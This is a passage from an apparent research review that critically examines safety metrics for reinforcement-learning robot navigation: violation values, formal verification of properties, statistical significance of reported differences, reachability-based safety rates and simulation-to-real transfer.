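CROP and the collision penalty differ only in how much they subtract from the reward after a collision. If CROP does better, it must be because of how it sets that amount. A smaller average penalty probably wouldn't explain the improvement, because Marzari reports that fixed penalties below 1 led to more unsafe behaviour.

The other comparisons are less clean:

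| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| CROP and collision penalty | Size of the penalty after a collision |
| Hand-written rules with and without a generated property | The generated property |
| CROP and hard-coded rules | Source, number and size of the regions, and perhaps the timing of the penalty |
| CROP and Lagrangian PPO | Objective, cost critic and threshold |

The timing of the penalty may matter because Marchesini and colleagues' algorithm can apply a hard-coded penalty well before a collision, while CROP's penalty always comes after one. If CROP performs better, the cause could be the timing or any difference between the regions.

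The 2025 experiment isolates the effect of adding a generated property, because one version added it to the same 15 hand-written rules. The experiment can't show whether merging boxes helps, because no version used learned boxes without merging them.

### Different yardsticks during training

In the thesis experiments, each method's violation value comes from its own collisions, as Marzari acknowledges, so a lower value does not necessarily mean a safer policy.

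Suppose policy A collides once in ten episodes, always by clipping the same corner, and would repeat the mistake at 90% of the points in the box around it. Policy B collides in every episode, in many different ways, and would repeat each mistake at 40% of the points. Policy B has the lower violation value even though it collides ten times as often, because the value measures the share of points at which a policy would repeat its past mistakes, not how often it collides.

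In the 2023 CROP study, the hard-coded version apparently used its hand-written rules for this calculation, while CROP used its collected boxes. The gap of 0.09 percentage points is therefore between two policies measured by different tests.

In the unseen room, the violation values are slightly below the cost for every method, even for hard-coded rules (79.7 against 84.9). A simple explanation would be that the program added one value of at most 1 for each collision. If so, the violation column is largely a second collision count, and its agreement with the cost is not independent evidence.

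### One set of rules for every policy

Formal verification checks each method against the same five hard-coded rules, so a lower score means the same thing for every method.

The scores still reflect only what those five rules cover. Each rule forbids moving or turning towards a nearby obstacle. None forbids standing still in the path of a moving cylinder, so a policy that never moved would get the best possible score, zero. The five also leave out the rules for the robot's back, which the hard-coded version used in training.

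Something similar happened in the 2021 experiments of Corsi and colleagues, where policies scored as surprisingly safe early in training because they tended to stay still or circle around one point. Safety also fell late in training, when the robots learned shorter and riskier paths. Violation values therefore need to be reported with success counts, as they are in both 2023 studies.

The verification tool measured how much of each region breaks the rule, although Marzari and colleagues describe the results as formal guarantees on the policies' behaviour. If the published scores are shares, as seems likely, CROP's policies broke the five rules in about 35% of each region on average when the obstacles were fixed. A controller that picked one of the six moves at random would break each rule about 17% of the time.

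The comparison with random moves is a little unfair, because a robot heading for its goal has a reason to turn towards some obstacles. A policy that ignored obstacles and turned towards the goal could break the left rule in up to half of its region, since the goal is on the left at half of the points. In the study by Marchesini and colleagues, plain PPO scored 0.49 and 0.50 on the left and right rules among fixed obstacles, and the violation penalty lowered these scores only to 0.46 and 0.42. Verification can rank such policies, but it did not prove any of them safe.

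### Testing on the training signal

A measure is weaker evidence of a policy's safety when the policy was trained on it, because the policy can learn to lower its violation value in the sampled regions without becoming safer elsewhere.

The collision penalty trains on collisions, hard-coded training on hand-written rules, and CROP on boxes around its own collisions. The most convincing result is therefore one where a method beats a rival on a measure that only the rival trained on. In the first study's unseen room, the policy trained with the violation penalty had fewer collisions than the policy trained on collisions. Its lower violation value in training is much less surprising, because it was penalized for violations.

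Marzari uses the same reasoning to argue that the formal tests should be fair, because CROP had trained to reduce violations of its own properties, not the hand-written ones used in the tests. This is a good defense of the 2023 results, where CROP had the lower total even though the hard-coded version had trained on the test rules.

The reply is weaker for the later verification results, because the test regions that Marzari had used CROP's boxes to tighten resembled the situations CROP had trained on. Someone who had not seen those boxes could write a fairer set of test regions.

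### How percentages became "collisions"

The largest safety claims in these studies are counts of collisions avoided, but the counts are really sampled network decisions. In the CROP study, a gap of 0.09 percentage points became 180 fewer collisions, and a gap of 5.87 points became 11,740. Both imply the same number of sampled points:

$$\frac{180}{0.0009} = \frac{11{,}740}{0.0587} = 200{,}000$$

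Marchesini and colleagues had used the same conversion but called the results "unsafe policy decisions", which is accurate. The number of points also varies from one publication to the next:

| Work | Gap | Reported as | Implied points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | 2.2 points | 1,320 fewer unsafe decisions | 60,000 |
| Marzari and colleagues, fixed obstacles | 5.87 points | 11,740 fewer collisions | 200,000 |
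| Marzari and colleagues, moving obstacles | 2.00 points | 4,000 fewer collisions | 200,000 |
| Marzari, moving obstacles | 2.00 points | 600 fewer collisions | 30,000 |

A gap of 2.00 points thus corresponds to 4,000 collisions in one paper and 600 in another. With 100 points per property instead of 10,000, the 11,740 would fall to about 117 for the same policies.

The figure of 200,000 is odd because, at 10,000 points per property, it requires 20 properties, and the hard-coded version had only five rules for fixed obstacles. The counts are also far too large to be collisions, since the penalty methods' average cost in that room was about 5 and could not fall by 11,740.

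The CROP study defends the conversion on the grounds that a lower violation value "directly maps into a lower cost". The thesis contradicts this, reporting that the methods ended training with similar average costs but significantly different violation values. If the thesis is right, a lower violation value did not correspond to fewer collisions in that experiment, and the conversion is a mistake.

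### Volume is not frequency

The abstract of the 2025 article by Marzari and colleagues describes the violation value as a risk and also as the size of an area where the policy breaks its rules. The two are the same only if every point in the area is equally likely. A more general version makes the choice of weights explicit:

$$V_\mu = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\bigl[\pi \text{ chooses the forbidden action at } x\bigr]$$

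Here $\mu$ is the distribution from which the program draws observations $x$. The published values use a uniform distribution over the property region. They would predict how often a robot breaks the rule when it applies only if $\mu$ matched the distribution of observations the robot meets in that region.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose flat surfaces take up 5% of a region's volume but account for 90% of the observations the robot meets there. Policy A makes the wrong choice only at flat surfaces, and policy B makes it everywhere else:

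| Policy | Violation value by volume | Violation value by visits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 10% |

Corsi and colleagues claim that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence is a pole-balancing task in which the violations fell in states that a policy rarely visited over 10,000 episodes. That supports the claim for this task, but policy A shows that it isn't true in general.

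### Laser scans that no room produces

The numbers in the last example are invented, but the forward rule, which limits only the front laser reading, has a similar imbalance. If the 11 lasers are evenly spaced over the front half-circle, neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart. When the robot faces a flat wall and the front beam reads 0.05, the beams on either side read about 0.053. Even when the square corner of a box points straight at the robot, they read only about 0.08.

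In a uniform sample, each neighbouring beam has a 90% probability of reading more than 0.1, so both do at 81% of the points. These points describe an object that is very close and so thin that only one beam hits it. If a reading of 1 means one metre, the object would have to be narrower than about three centimetres. Most of the score therefore depends on how the policy responds to objects about as thin as a broom handle, even though the room is full of boxes.

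With more lasers, realistic scans take up an even smaller part of the region. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) simulates a small car with 21 lidar rays in a hallway. Apart from sensor noise, the car's two position coordinates and its heading determine all 21 readings, so the possible scans fill almost none of a 21-dimensional box.

Learned boxes have an advantage here because each one starts from a scan that the simulator produced. The advantage shrinks as boxes merge, since most of a merged box can lie outside the boxes that formed it.

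Other verification researchers have tried to exclude unrealistic inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that when a tool searches all possible images of handwritten digits, the violations it finds are often random noise and "arguably of little value". Restricting the search with a second network, trained on real digits, gave recognizable examples. *VeriFlow* (2024) similarly restricts verification to inputs that are likely under a learned model of the data. Neither result comes from a robot, but a model trained on recorded laser scans could exclude unrealistic inputs there too.

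*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) calls properties that link a range of inputs to a range of outputs "simplistic" for judging the safety of a whole system. It instead models the laser scanner and the robot's motion together with the network, to check what happens as the robot moves through a known environment. This method could apply to the simulated test rooms, although a mapless robot may work in rooms nobody has modelled.

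### The case for measuring by volume

But weighting by visits can miss mistakes that would matter elsewhere, because a robot's visits depend on its policy and on the room. Corsi and colleagues make this argument in favour of formal verification, which can find dangerous decisions in situations that ordinary testing almost never reaches. If nobody knows where a robot will work, a uniform sample at least doesn't favour one building.

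There is also some evidence that violation rates track danger. Corsi and colleagues selected six aircraft collision-avoidance networks that had all reached the maximum reward but had different violation rates on two simple rules. They estimated each network's collision rate by comparing its choices with the correct ones in a set of dangerous situations:

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
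| About 50% | 14.21% |
| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |

The order is the same in both columns, which is encouraging for a measure based on only two rules. But the networks were not trained to reduce their violation rates, and a robot trained on the measure may find ways to lower the score that do less to prevent collisions. The estimate also comes from checking individual decisions against a dataset instead of counting collisions in flight.

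In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues suggest estimating either the size of unsafe regions or their "probability mass", meaning how likely the system is to enter them. They also point out that a policy affects which states the system encounters. Reporting both figures would show whether a method's advantage comes from situations the robot actually encounters.

### Are the differences larger than the noise?

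For their use of ten training runs per method, Marchesini and colleagues cite a statistical guide, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). One of the tests it covers is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error and allows the methods to have different spreads:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n + s_2^2/n}}$$

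Here $\bar{x}$ is a method's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs. On the forward rule with moving obstacles, CROP scored 0.09 ± 0.07 and hard-coded training 0.15 ± 0.1. That gives

$$t = \frac{0.15 - 0.09}{\sqrt{(0.1^2 + 0.07^2)/10}} \approx 1.6$$

With ten runs per method, $t$ has to exceed about 2.1 to meet the usual 5% standard. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 14% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for all five rules, with positive values favouring CROP:

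| Forbidden move | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Right | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Left | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Forward and right | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Forward and left | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Only one of the ten values exceeds 2.1. In ten independent tests of equally good methods, at least one value would exceed it about 40% of the time. The scores also can't fall below zero, so their distribution may be skewed. Colas and colleagues found that skewed results with unequal spreads can roughly double the false positive rate. The verification results are therefore compatible with no real difference between learned and hard-coded properties.

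CROP's lead over the collision penalty is much better supported. Six of the ten corresponding $t$ values are above 3, and three remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. In the unseen room, however, the lead is clearer on the violation value ($t$ about 3.2) than on collisions (about 1.8), as one would expect if CROP had partly learned to do well on its own measure.

The studies also rank methods by adding up their scores on all the rules, but they report no standard deviations for the totals. For moving obstacles, CROP's total was 1.66 and the hard-coded version's was 1.83. The $t$ statistic for this difference would be about 1.4 if scores on different rules varied independently, and about 0.7 if runs that did badly on one rule did badly on all of them. It could also be above 1.4, because a policy that turns left too often may turn right less. Calculating the actual value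 requires the totals from individual runs.

Ten runs are enough when the effect is large. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the averages differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, and ten runs detect the difference easily. The gap on the forward rule is only about 0.7 standard deviations. Ten runs would detect a real difference of that size only about 30% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 33 runs per method. The lack of a clear result is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of property are equally good.

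Chance does not plausibly explain the hard-coded version's cost of 84.9 in the unseen room, because the difference from CROP's cost gives a $t$ of about 9. But a t-test does not show whether the difference came from a bad policy or a mistake in the test procedure.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

If the ten hard-coded policies still exist, the easiest step is to run them again in the unseen room and record their routes, which requires no new training. A much lower cost than before would suggest a problem with the original test. If the cost is similar, the routes would show where the robots collide and whether any rule applied there.

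A new experiment could then change one part of the training signal at a time:

| Version | Property regions | When the penalty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | None | After a collision |
| Early rules | Hand-written | On any step inside a region |
| Late rules | Hand-written | After a collision inside a region |
| Late rules with backup | Hand-written | After any collision, with a penalty of 1 if no rule applies |
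| Separate boxes | Learned, never merged | After a collision |
| CROP | Learned and merged | After a collision |
| Frozen boxes | Learned in an earlier run, then fixed | On any step inside a region |

Four comparisons would matter most. Comparing early and late rules would isolate the effect of timing, the only difference between them. Adding the backup would show how much harm comes from collisions that no rule covers. Comparing separate boxes with CROP would isolate the effect of merging, since they are otherwise the same. Early rules and frozen boxes apply their penalties in the same way, so any difference between their results would come from the regions. The hand-written rules could also be given the same widths as the learned boxes, to separate the effect of the regions' source from that of their size.

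With a correction for four planned tests, detecting a gap of 0.7 standard deviations would take about 50 runs per version, or 350 in total. Every version should get the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort. Each seed can produce the same obstacle movements for every version, so comparing results seed by seed may reduce the noise.

The main outcome should be collisions and goals reached in many unseen rooms. To get a common violation value from realistic observations, the program could pool equal numbers of observations from each version and test every policy on that pool. Someone who has not seen the learned boxes should write the rules for that test.

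If gaps in the rules caused the high cost in 2023, robots using the late rules should collide often, and the backup should prevent most of those collisions. If the early rules do as well as the frozen boxes, learning the regions probably contributed little to CROP's advantage in 2023. If CROP does better when measured by volume but not on the pooled observations, its advantage lies mostly in situations that these robots rarely encounter.

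## Do different safety measures rank policies in the same order?

A violation value describes what a policy would do across a region of possible inputs. Most navigation studies instead judge safety from the trips a robot makes, usually by counting collisions or adding up cost. These measures often, but not always, rank policies in the same order, because each leaves out something that another counts.

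### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Trips with at least one collision | How many collisions a trip has, and how long they last |
| Average cost | Unsafe steps per trip | Whether those steps come together or apart |
| Cost during training | Unsafe steps while the policy is learning | How the finished policy behaves |
| Longest unsafe run | Unsafe steps in a row | Every shorter run |
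| Reachability safety rate | Visited states that pass a check for imminent collisions | Whether the trip ended in a crash |

Some studies report several safety measures. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports the collision rate and an "intrusion time ratio", the share of steps in which the robot enters space that people are about to occupy. A robot that keeps cutting in front of people without touching anyone would have a collision rate of zero but a high intrusion time ratio.

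The ranking can also depend on which trips a study counts. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, divide the rate of collision-free arrivals by the rate of all arrivals. Suppose one policy arrives on 50 trips out of 100, 45 of them without a collision, and another arrives on 90, 63 of them without a collision. The second has more collision-free arrivals, but the first has the higher ratio (90% against 70%). The benchmark also counts the steps spent in collision, which distinguishes a brief graze from sustained contact.

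*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the goals a robot reaches during training without any violation. A goal reached with one unsafe step is excluded, as is a goal reached with 500, so a few very unsafe episodes can't dominate the result, but the count also doesn't measure how bad the violations were.

Cost during training measures something different from the other measures, because a method can meet its threshold by the end after violating it for much of training, as the Lagrangian methods did in Marzari and colleagues' navigation experiments. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often training rounds exceed the threshold after the first 30% of training and how quickly the policy gets back under it. Both figures matter a great deal if the robot learns on real hardware, but much less than the finished policy's behavior if it learns in simulation.

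### Ten unsafe steps, together or apart

Suppose two robots each make a trip of 100 steps and spend ten of them too close to an obstacle:

| Trace | Unsafe steps | Cost | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive | 41 to 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Scattered | 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 | 10 | 1 |

The cost is the same, but the robots may have behaved very differently. The first might have been stuck against a box or scraping along a wall, while the second drifted too close ten times and corrected itself each time.

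Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which distinguishes the two traces. It takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each batch of training episodes and averages over batches. The published scores are fractions, which suggests that they give the run as a share of the episode. On that scale, the consecutive trace would score 0.10 and the scattered one 0.01.

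The consecutive trace isn't always worse, since a run of unsafe steps can be a single crash, as it typically was for Pfeiffer and colleagues' robot. If each unsafe step in the scattered trace is a separate impact, most people would prefer the robot that crashed once and took ten steps to get free. EMCC is useful alongside a cost figure but could be misleading on its own.

In Eckel and colleagues' benchmark, the clearest disagreement between measures came from a task called Circle2D-3. It compared CPO, the constrained method described earlier, with WCSAC, which constrains CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. The two had equal cost per training step, but late in training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. WCSAC's unsafe steps came in much longer runs, which average cost doesn't measure. Constraining CVaR doesn't prevent long runs, because it limits the total cost of bad episodes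 and not how that cost is distributed within them.

The two scores are not quite comparable, because the methods collect data differently. CPO learns only from fresh data and gathers 10 to 20 episodes per batch, while WCSAC reuses old data and gathers one episode at a time. EMCC uses the maximum over each batch, which tends to be larger when the batch has more episodes. For example, a policy might have a 10% chance of being unsafe for half of any given episode, and otherwise be perfectly safe. Its EMCC would be 0.05 with one episode per batch. With 15, the chance of at least one unsafe episode rises to 79%, and the EMCC rises to 0.40. This bias raises CPO's score, so the true difference on Circle2D-3 may be larger than the published one.

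The benchmark used only three training runs per method, which is a more serious limitation. *CRAX* found that three runs can make results look more certain than they are. On two of its tasks, the confidence interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

### What happened to the idea

No later study appears to have adopted EMCC by name, but some have used similar measures. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest share of unsafe steps in any window of 1,000 steps. With a window of ten, the two traces above would score 100% and 10%. This measure is less affected by brief interruptions in a run of unsafe steps. If the first robot had one safe step in the middle of its ten unsafe ones, its longest unsafe run would fall from ten to five, but its worst window would still be 90%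 unsafe.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how long violations last when robot arms handle objects. When the arm pressed too hard on something, the longest run above the force limit was typically one step on tabletop tasks and four on kitchen tasks. When it tilted an object too far or pushed a neighbouring object out of place, the violation typically lasted for dozens of steps. A measure based on run length would therefore rate nudging an object out of place as worse than hitting it hard. The same problem could arise in navigation, where a full-speed crash may last one step and a slow scrape twenty.

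### How often, and by how much

Fan and colleagues score severity directly, by how far a violation goes past its limit. In their kitchen tasks, how closely frequency and severity agreed depended partly on which violations they counted. A policy called π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, at 12.3% of attempts, but the worst severity score. It succeeded in only 32.4% of attempts, so it had few opportunities for an unsafe success. Over all attempts, including failed ones, it broke a safety rule 55.9% of the time, more often than every policy but one.

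*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* provides a cleaner example. Its policies adapt to an unfamiliar task without retraining, and each set of test episodes has its own cost budget. Average excess cost, the amount over budget averaged across all episodes, is a product of two things:

$$\text{average excess} = \Pr(\text{over budget}) \times \text{average overshoot when over budget}$$

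The table compares a method called Safe AD with A-Lag, which adds a multiplier that responds to the costs observed during the test. In the tasks, simulated robots run under hidden speed limits.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Average overshoot | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | About 6 | About 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | About 12 | About 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | About 20 | About 2.5 |
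| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | About 13 | About 2.0 |

In Ant, A-Lag went over budget half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so their average excess was the same. In HalfCheetah, Safe AD went over budget less often, but A-Lag had a lower excess and a lower mean cost.

In the study's two navigation tasks, the measures agreed. A third method, CDT, did worse than Safe AD on all three:

| Task | Method | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess |
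|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | Safe AD | 10.0 | 13.9% | 4.2 |
| Point robot | CDT | 17.0 | 19.5% | 8.5 |
| Car robot | Safe AD | 14.8 | 20.7% | 5.8 |
| Car robot | CDT | 21.0 | 27.0% | 9.5 |

The choice of measure may therefore matter less in navigation than in running tasks, but the evidence is limited to two tasks and three methods.

### How the VIA safety rate works

All these measures record what happened on a trip. He and colleagues wanted to know what could have happened if the sensors had been slightly wrong. Their framework is called VIA, and it combines the CVaR training described earlier with a check on the finished policy. For each state on a recorded trip, the check works as follows:

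1. **Bound the sensor error.** The program assumes that every input to the network could be off by up to 0.01 in either direction.
2. **Bound the actions.** A tool called POLAR calculates a range of forward speeds and a range of turning speeds that together contain every action the network could choose from those inputs. The ranges may be wider than necessary, but they can't be too narrow.
3. **Pick nine actions.** The program takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each range and combines them in every way.
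4. **Simulate them.** It moves a model of the robot with each action for one control interval and looks at the area the robot sweeps through.
5. **Check for a collision.** The state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle with all nine actions.

The safety rate is the share of states that pass. POLAR follows the possible inputs through the network layer by layer, using a polynomial to approximate each unit's output and an interval to bound the approximation error. The errors build up in larger networks, so He and colleagues used hidden layers of only 26 units. Even then, the check took 2.5 seconds per state on average.

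Only the second step gives a guarantee. An action between the nine samples could still cause a collision, and He and colleagues say that the check as a whole isn't a formal proof of safety. The check also covers only one control interval, so a robot driving straight at a wall can pass it until just before reaching the wall.

For VIA, the ranges of possible actions were narrow, averaging 0.019 metres per second for forward speed and 0.087 radians per second for turning in simulation. Over a full second, actions at opposite ends of these ranges would differ by about two centimetres in distance and five degrees in heading. The nine actions are therefore nearly the same, and whether a state passes probably depends mostly on how close the robot is to an obstacle and where it is heading.

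The check also holds one of the policy's inputs, the remaining cost budget, at its starting value, but the budget changes at every step of a real trip. Even if the robot incurred no cost, the update formula would multiply the budget by about 2.5 over 91 steps. The network that POLAR examined could therefore behave somewhat differently from the one that drove the robot.

### Seven methods compared

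He and colleagues compared VIA with six other methods, all built on the learning algorithm TD3, a successor to DDPG. Plain TD3 and TD7 have no safety constraint. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO constrain expected cost, and the last three methods constrain CVaR. The last three columns give the safety rate in per cent.

| Method | Collided | Average cost | All trips | Successful trips | Collision trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
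| TD3 | 15.0% | Not given | 98.4 | 98.9 | 85.2 |
| TD7 | 12.0% | Not given | 95.1 | 97.3 | 84.7 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3 | 97.4 | 86.4 |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 91.7 |
| WCSAC | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| CVaR-CPO | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 87.2 |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 94.4 |

He and colleagues report that RCPO had the lowest average cost, so it would rank as the safest method by cost alone. But VIA had higher safety rates and fewer collisions. They conclude that rankings by cost and by reachability can differ, and that the safety rate reveals risks that cost does not.

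### Do the rankings really diverge?

The cost figures don't support a reversal. RCPO's cost was 1.17 ± 1.46 and VIA's was 1.52 ± 1.53, a gap of 0.35. With five training runs each, the standard error of the gap is about 0.95. If the two methods had the same true cost, a gap at least this large would appear about 70% of the time.

VIA's lead in the overall safety rate is much more certain, at 1.7 points with a standard error of about 0.3. This suggests that the safety rate can reveal a difference between the two policies that average cost doesn't. That is useful, but it doesn't show that average cost ranks them in the wrong order.

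The other constrained methods add little evidence that the measures rank policies differently. Across the five methods, cost and the overall safety rate order eight of the ten pairs the same way. They disagree on RCPO versus VIA and on SAC-Lagrangian versus CVaR-CPO, but the safety rates in the second pair differ by only 0.2 points, well within the noise.

A more convincing reversal, between plain TD3 and RCPO, counts against the safety rate as a measure. TD3 collided on 15.0% of trips, almost four times as often as RCPO (4.0%), yet it had the higher overall safety rate, 98.4% against 97.4%. Both gaps are a little over 2.5 standard errors, so neither looks like pure chance.

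Across all seven methods, the safety rate and the collision rate rank 16 of the 20 pairs that aren't tied on collisions in the same order. Three of the four disagreements involve TD3. He and colleagues don't report an average cost for TD3, so we can't tell whether cost would have ranked it correctly.

### How fatal states disappear in an average

The check took about 3.8 minutes per trip at 2.5 seconds per state, so a trip had about 91 states. One fatal state on such a trip lowers its safety rate by only 1.1 percentage points, even though the robot crashes.

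Two invented policies each make 100 trips of 91 states. Policy A crashes on 15 trips, and only the last state before each crash fails the check. Policy B never crashes, but on ten trips it passes through a narrow gap, where 20 states in a row fail the check each time.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a collision | 15% | 0% | B |
| States that pass | 99.8% | 97.8% | A |
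| Longest run of failed states | 1 | 20 | A |
| Trips with no failed state | 85% | 90% | B |

The close passes are risky because a slightly larger sensor error could turn them into collisions. But the average over states gives 20 near misses 20 times the weight of one crash.

Trips that run out of time can distort the average further. TD3 neither arrived nor collided on 8.3% of trips. Such a trip lasts 300 steps, so it counts more than three times as much as an average one. A robot that has stalled in open space would pass the check at nearly every step, which may partly explain TD3's high score. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, deals with the same problem by also reporting how many of a task's safety-critical situations the robot encountered. A policy that stalls early encounters few of them, so its good safety score is weak evidence that it is safe.

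He and colleagues report collision trips separately, which prevents successful trips from masking the failures. But these figures are based on only about one collision for VIA and two for RCPO, and they also depend on how long the robot drove before it crashed. One failed state in a trip of 18 states gives a safety rate of 94.4%, and one in a trip of 12 gives 91.7%. These match the published figures for VIA and RCPO, so a gap of this size could arise simply because one robot crashed six steps later than the other.

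The length of trips can even reverse a ranking. He and colleagues say that safety improved consistently as VIA's constraint focused on a smaller share of the worst episodes, but the overall safety rate first fell:

| Constraint covers | Collided | Successful trips | Collision trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% | 12.0% | 99.5 | 87.3 | 98.7 |
| Worst 50% | 10.0% | 99.6 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
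| Worst 10% | 1.7% | 99.6 | 94.4 | 99.1 |

The middle setting had a higher safety rate than the loosest one on both successful trips and collision trips, and it had fewer collisions, yet its overall safety rate was 1.1 percentage points lower. If the overall rate pools the states from all trips, the middle setting's collision trips must have lasted about three times as long as its successful ones, which gave the collision trips more weight in the average.

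## Do good safety scores in simulation carry over to real robots?

The 2023 studies don't answer this question because neither reports how many trips the real robot made or how often it hit something. Marchesini and colleagues offer only their video of a real TurtleBot3. Marzari and colleagues also filmed one, comparing CROP with the hard-coded version in several awkward situations, and called this a "qualitative validation".

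A count of collisions with solid obstacles might have helped to explain the hard-coded version's cost of 84.9 in simulation.

### 500 trips with a real robot

He et al. trained their VIA policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, then ran it on a Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot. They counted the outcomes of 500 trips in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulation.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
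|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, successful trips | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, collision trips | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Safety rate, all trips | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The collision rate was almost five times as high on the real robot as in simulation, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the simulated rate is based on only about one collision, compared with 40 for the real rate. A policy with a true collision rate of 8% would have at most one collision in 50 trips about one time in 12.

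The overall safety rate, the share of visited states that pass VIA's collision check, barely changed. He and colleagues conclude that the policy "maintains verified safety margins even under real-world perturbations", but collisions have little effect on this average, as in simulation. On the real-world trips with a collision, 9% of states failed the check. The robot crashed on one trip in twelve, so if all trips had the same number of states, those failures would lower the overall rate by only 0.7 percentage points. A small improvement on the successful trips offset much of that.

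The check also leaves out some likely causes of the crashes. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the difficulties of physical deployment, including sensor noise and delays in the robot's response to commands. Their check allows for small sensor errors, but its simulated robot responds to every command immediately, so a real robot that responds late can hit an obstacle from a state that passed the check.

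They also point out that the ranges of possible actions were about as narrow on the Jackal as in simulation (0.020 against 0.019 metres per second for forward speed, and 0.099 against 0.087 radians per second for turning). The same network produced both sets of ranges, so the similarity mainly suggests that the network received similar inputs, and doesn't show that the robot moved as commanded.

VIA is the only one of the seven methods with measured results on the Jackal robot. For comparison, He and colleagues show one path on which a baseline policy came within half a metre of an obstacle. This is not enough to tell whether the methods would rank the same on the real robot as in simulation.

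### Choosing among 780 policies

Verification can also reject faulty policies before they run on a real robot. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 policies for a TurtleBot3 with seven lasers, 260 with each of three algorithms: PPO, a deep Q-network (DDQN), and Reinforce, an older method that learns from the returns of whole episodes. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so success rate alone gave little reason to prefer one over another.

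They checked each policy against six rules. Three forbid driving forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 centimetres, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and the other directions are clear. The other three forbid endless loops, in which the robot alternates between right and left turns or keeps turning the same way. These policies always make the same choice given the same inputs, so a robot that turns back to its starting position without moving forward will repeat the loop forever.

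To check for loops, the verifier needs a model of how one laser scan leads to the next, which is difficult without a map. The team solved this by making each turn 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighbouring lasers. After a right turn, every reading moves one laser to the left, and only one reading is new. A full circle is then a sequence of 12 linked decisions.

The verification tool Marabou found faults in nearly every policy:

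| Algorithm | Policies that broke a collision rule | Policies that could alternate turns forever |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 |

Of the policies tested, 752 broke at least one collision rule, and 778 broke at least one of the six rules. The two that broke none were both PPO policies. One would drive towards an obstacle just over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other would not move forward if the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres. Amir and colleagues prefer the first because an overcautious robot may never reach a goal that is close to an obstacle.

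However, a policy could pass the collision rules and still choose to drive into an obstacle, as long as the forward move won by less than a set margin. The team used this margin to compare the three algorithms fairly, because they score moves on different scales. They set it higher than the winning margin in about three quarters of the decisions they sampled from ordinary trips. The two remaining policies are probably safer than the rest, but the test didn't prove that they always obey the collision rules.

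The team then tried some of the faulty policies on a real TurtleBot3 and filmed the unwanted behaviour. This confirms that the faults also occur outside the simulator. Without counts, we can't tell how often they would occur on ordinary trips, but the policies' high success in training suggests that many of them are rare.

Rare faults are easy to miss in testing. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, selected five policies for Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task. None collided in 100 random trials, yet the verification tool Marabou found unsafe inputs for all five. In another test, the same policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If those are shares of trips, even the worst policy would complete 100 trips without a collision more than half the time.

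### A layer that corrects the policy

If nearly every policy has faults, rejecting the faulty ones may leave nothing to use. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, instead keep the policy and add a layer that corrects its actions. The first two steps happen before the robot is in use, and the rest happen while it drives:

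1. During training, the program records the observations and actions that led to collisions.
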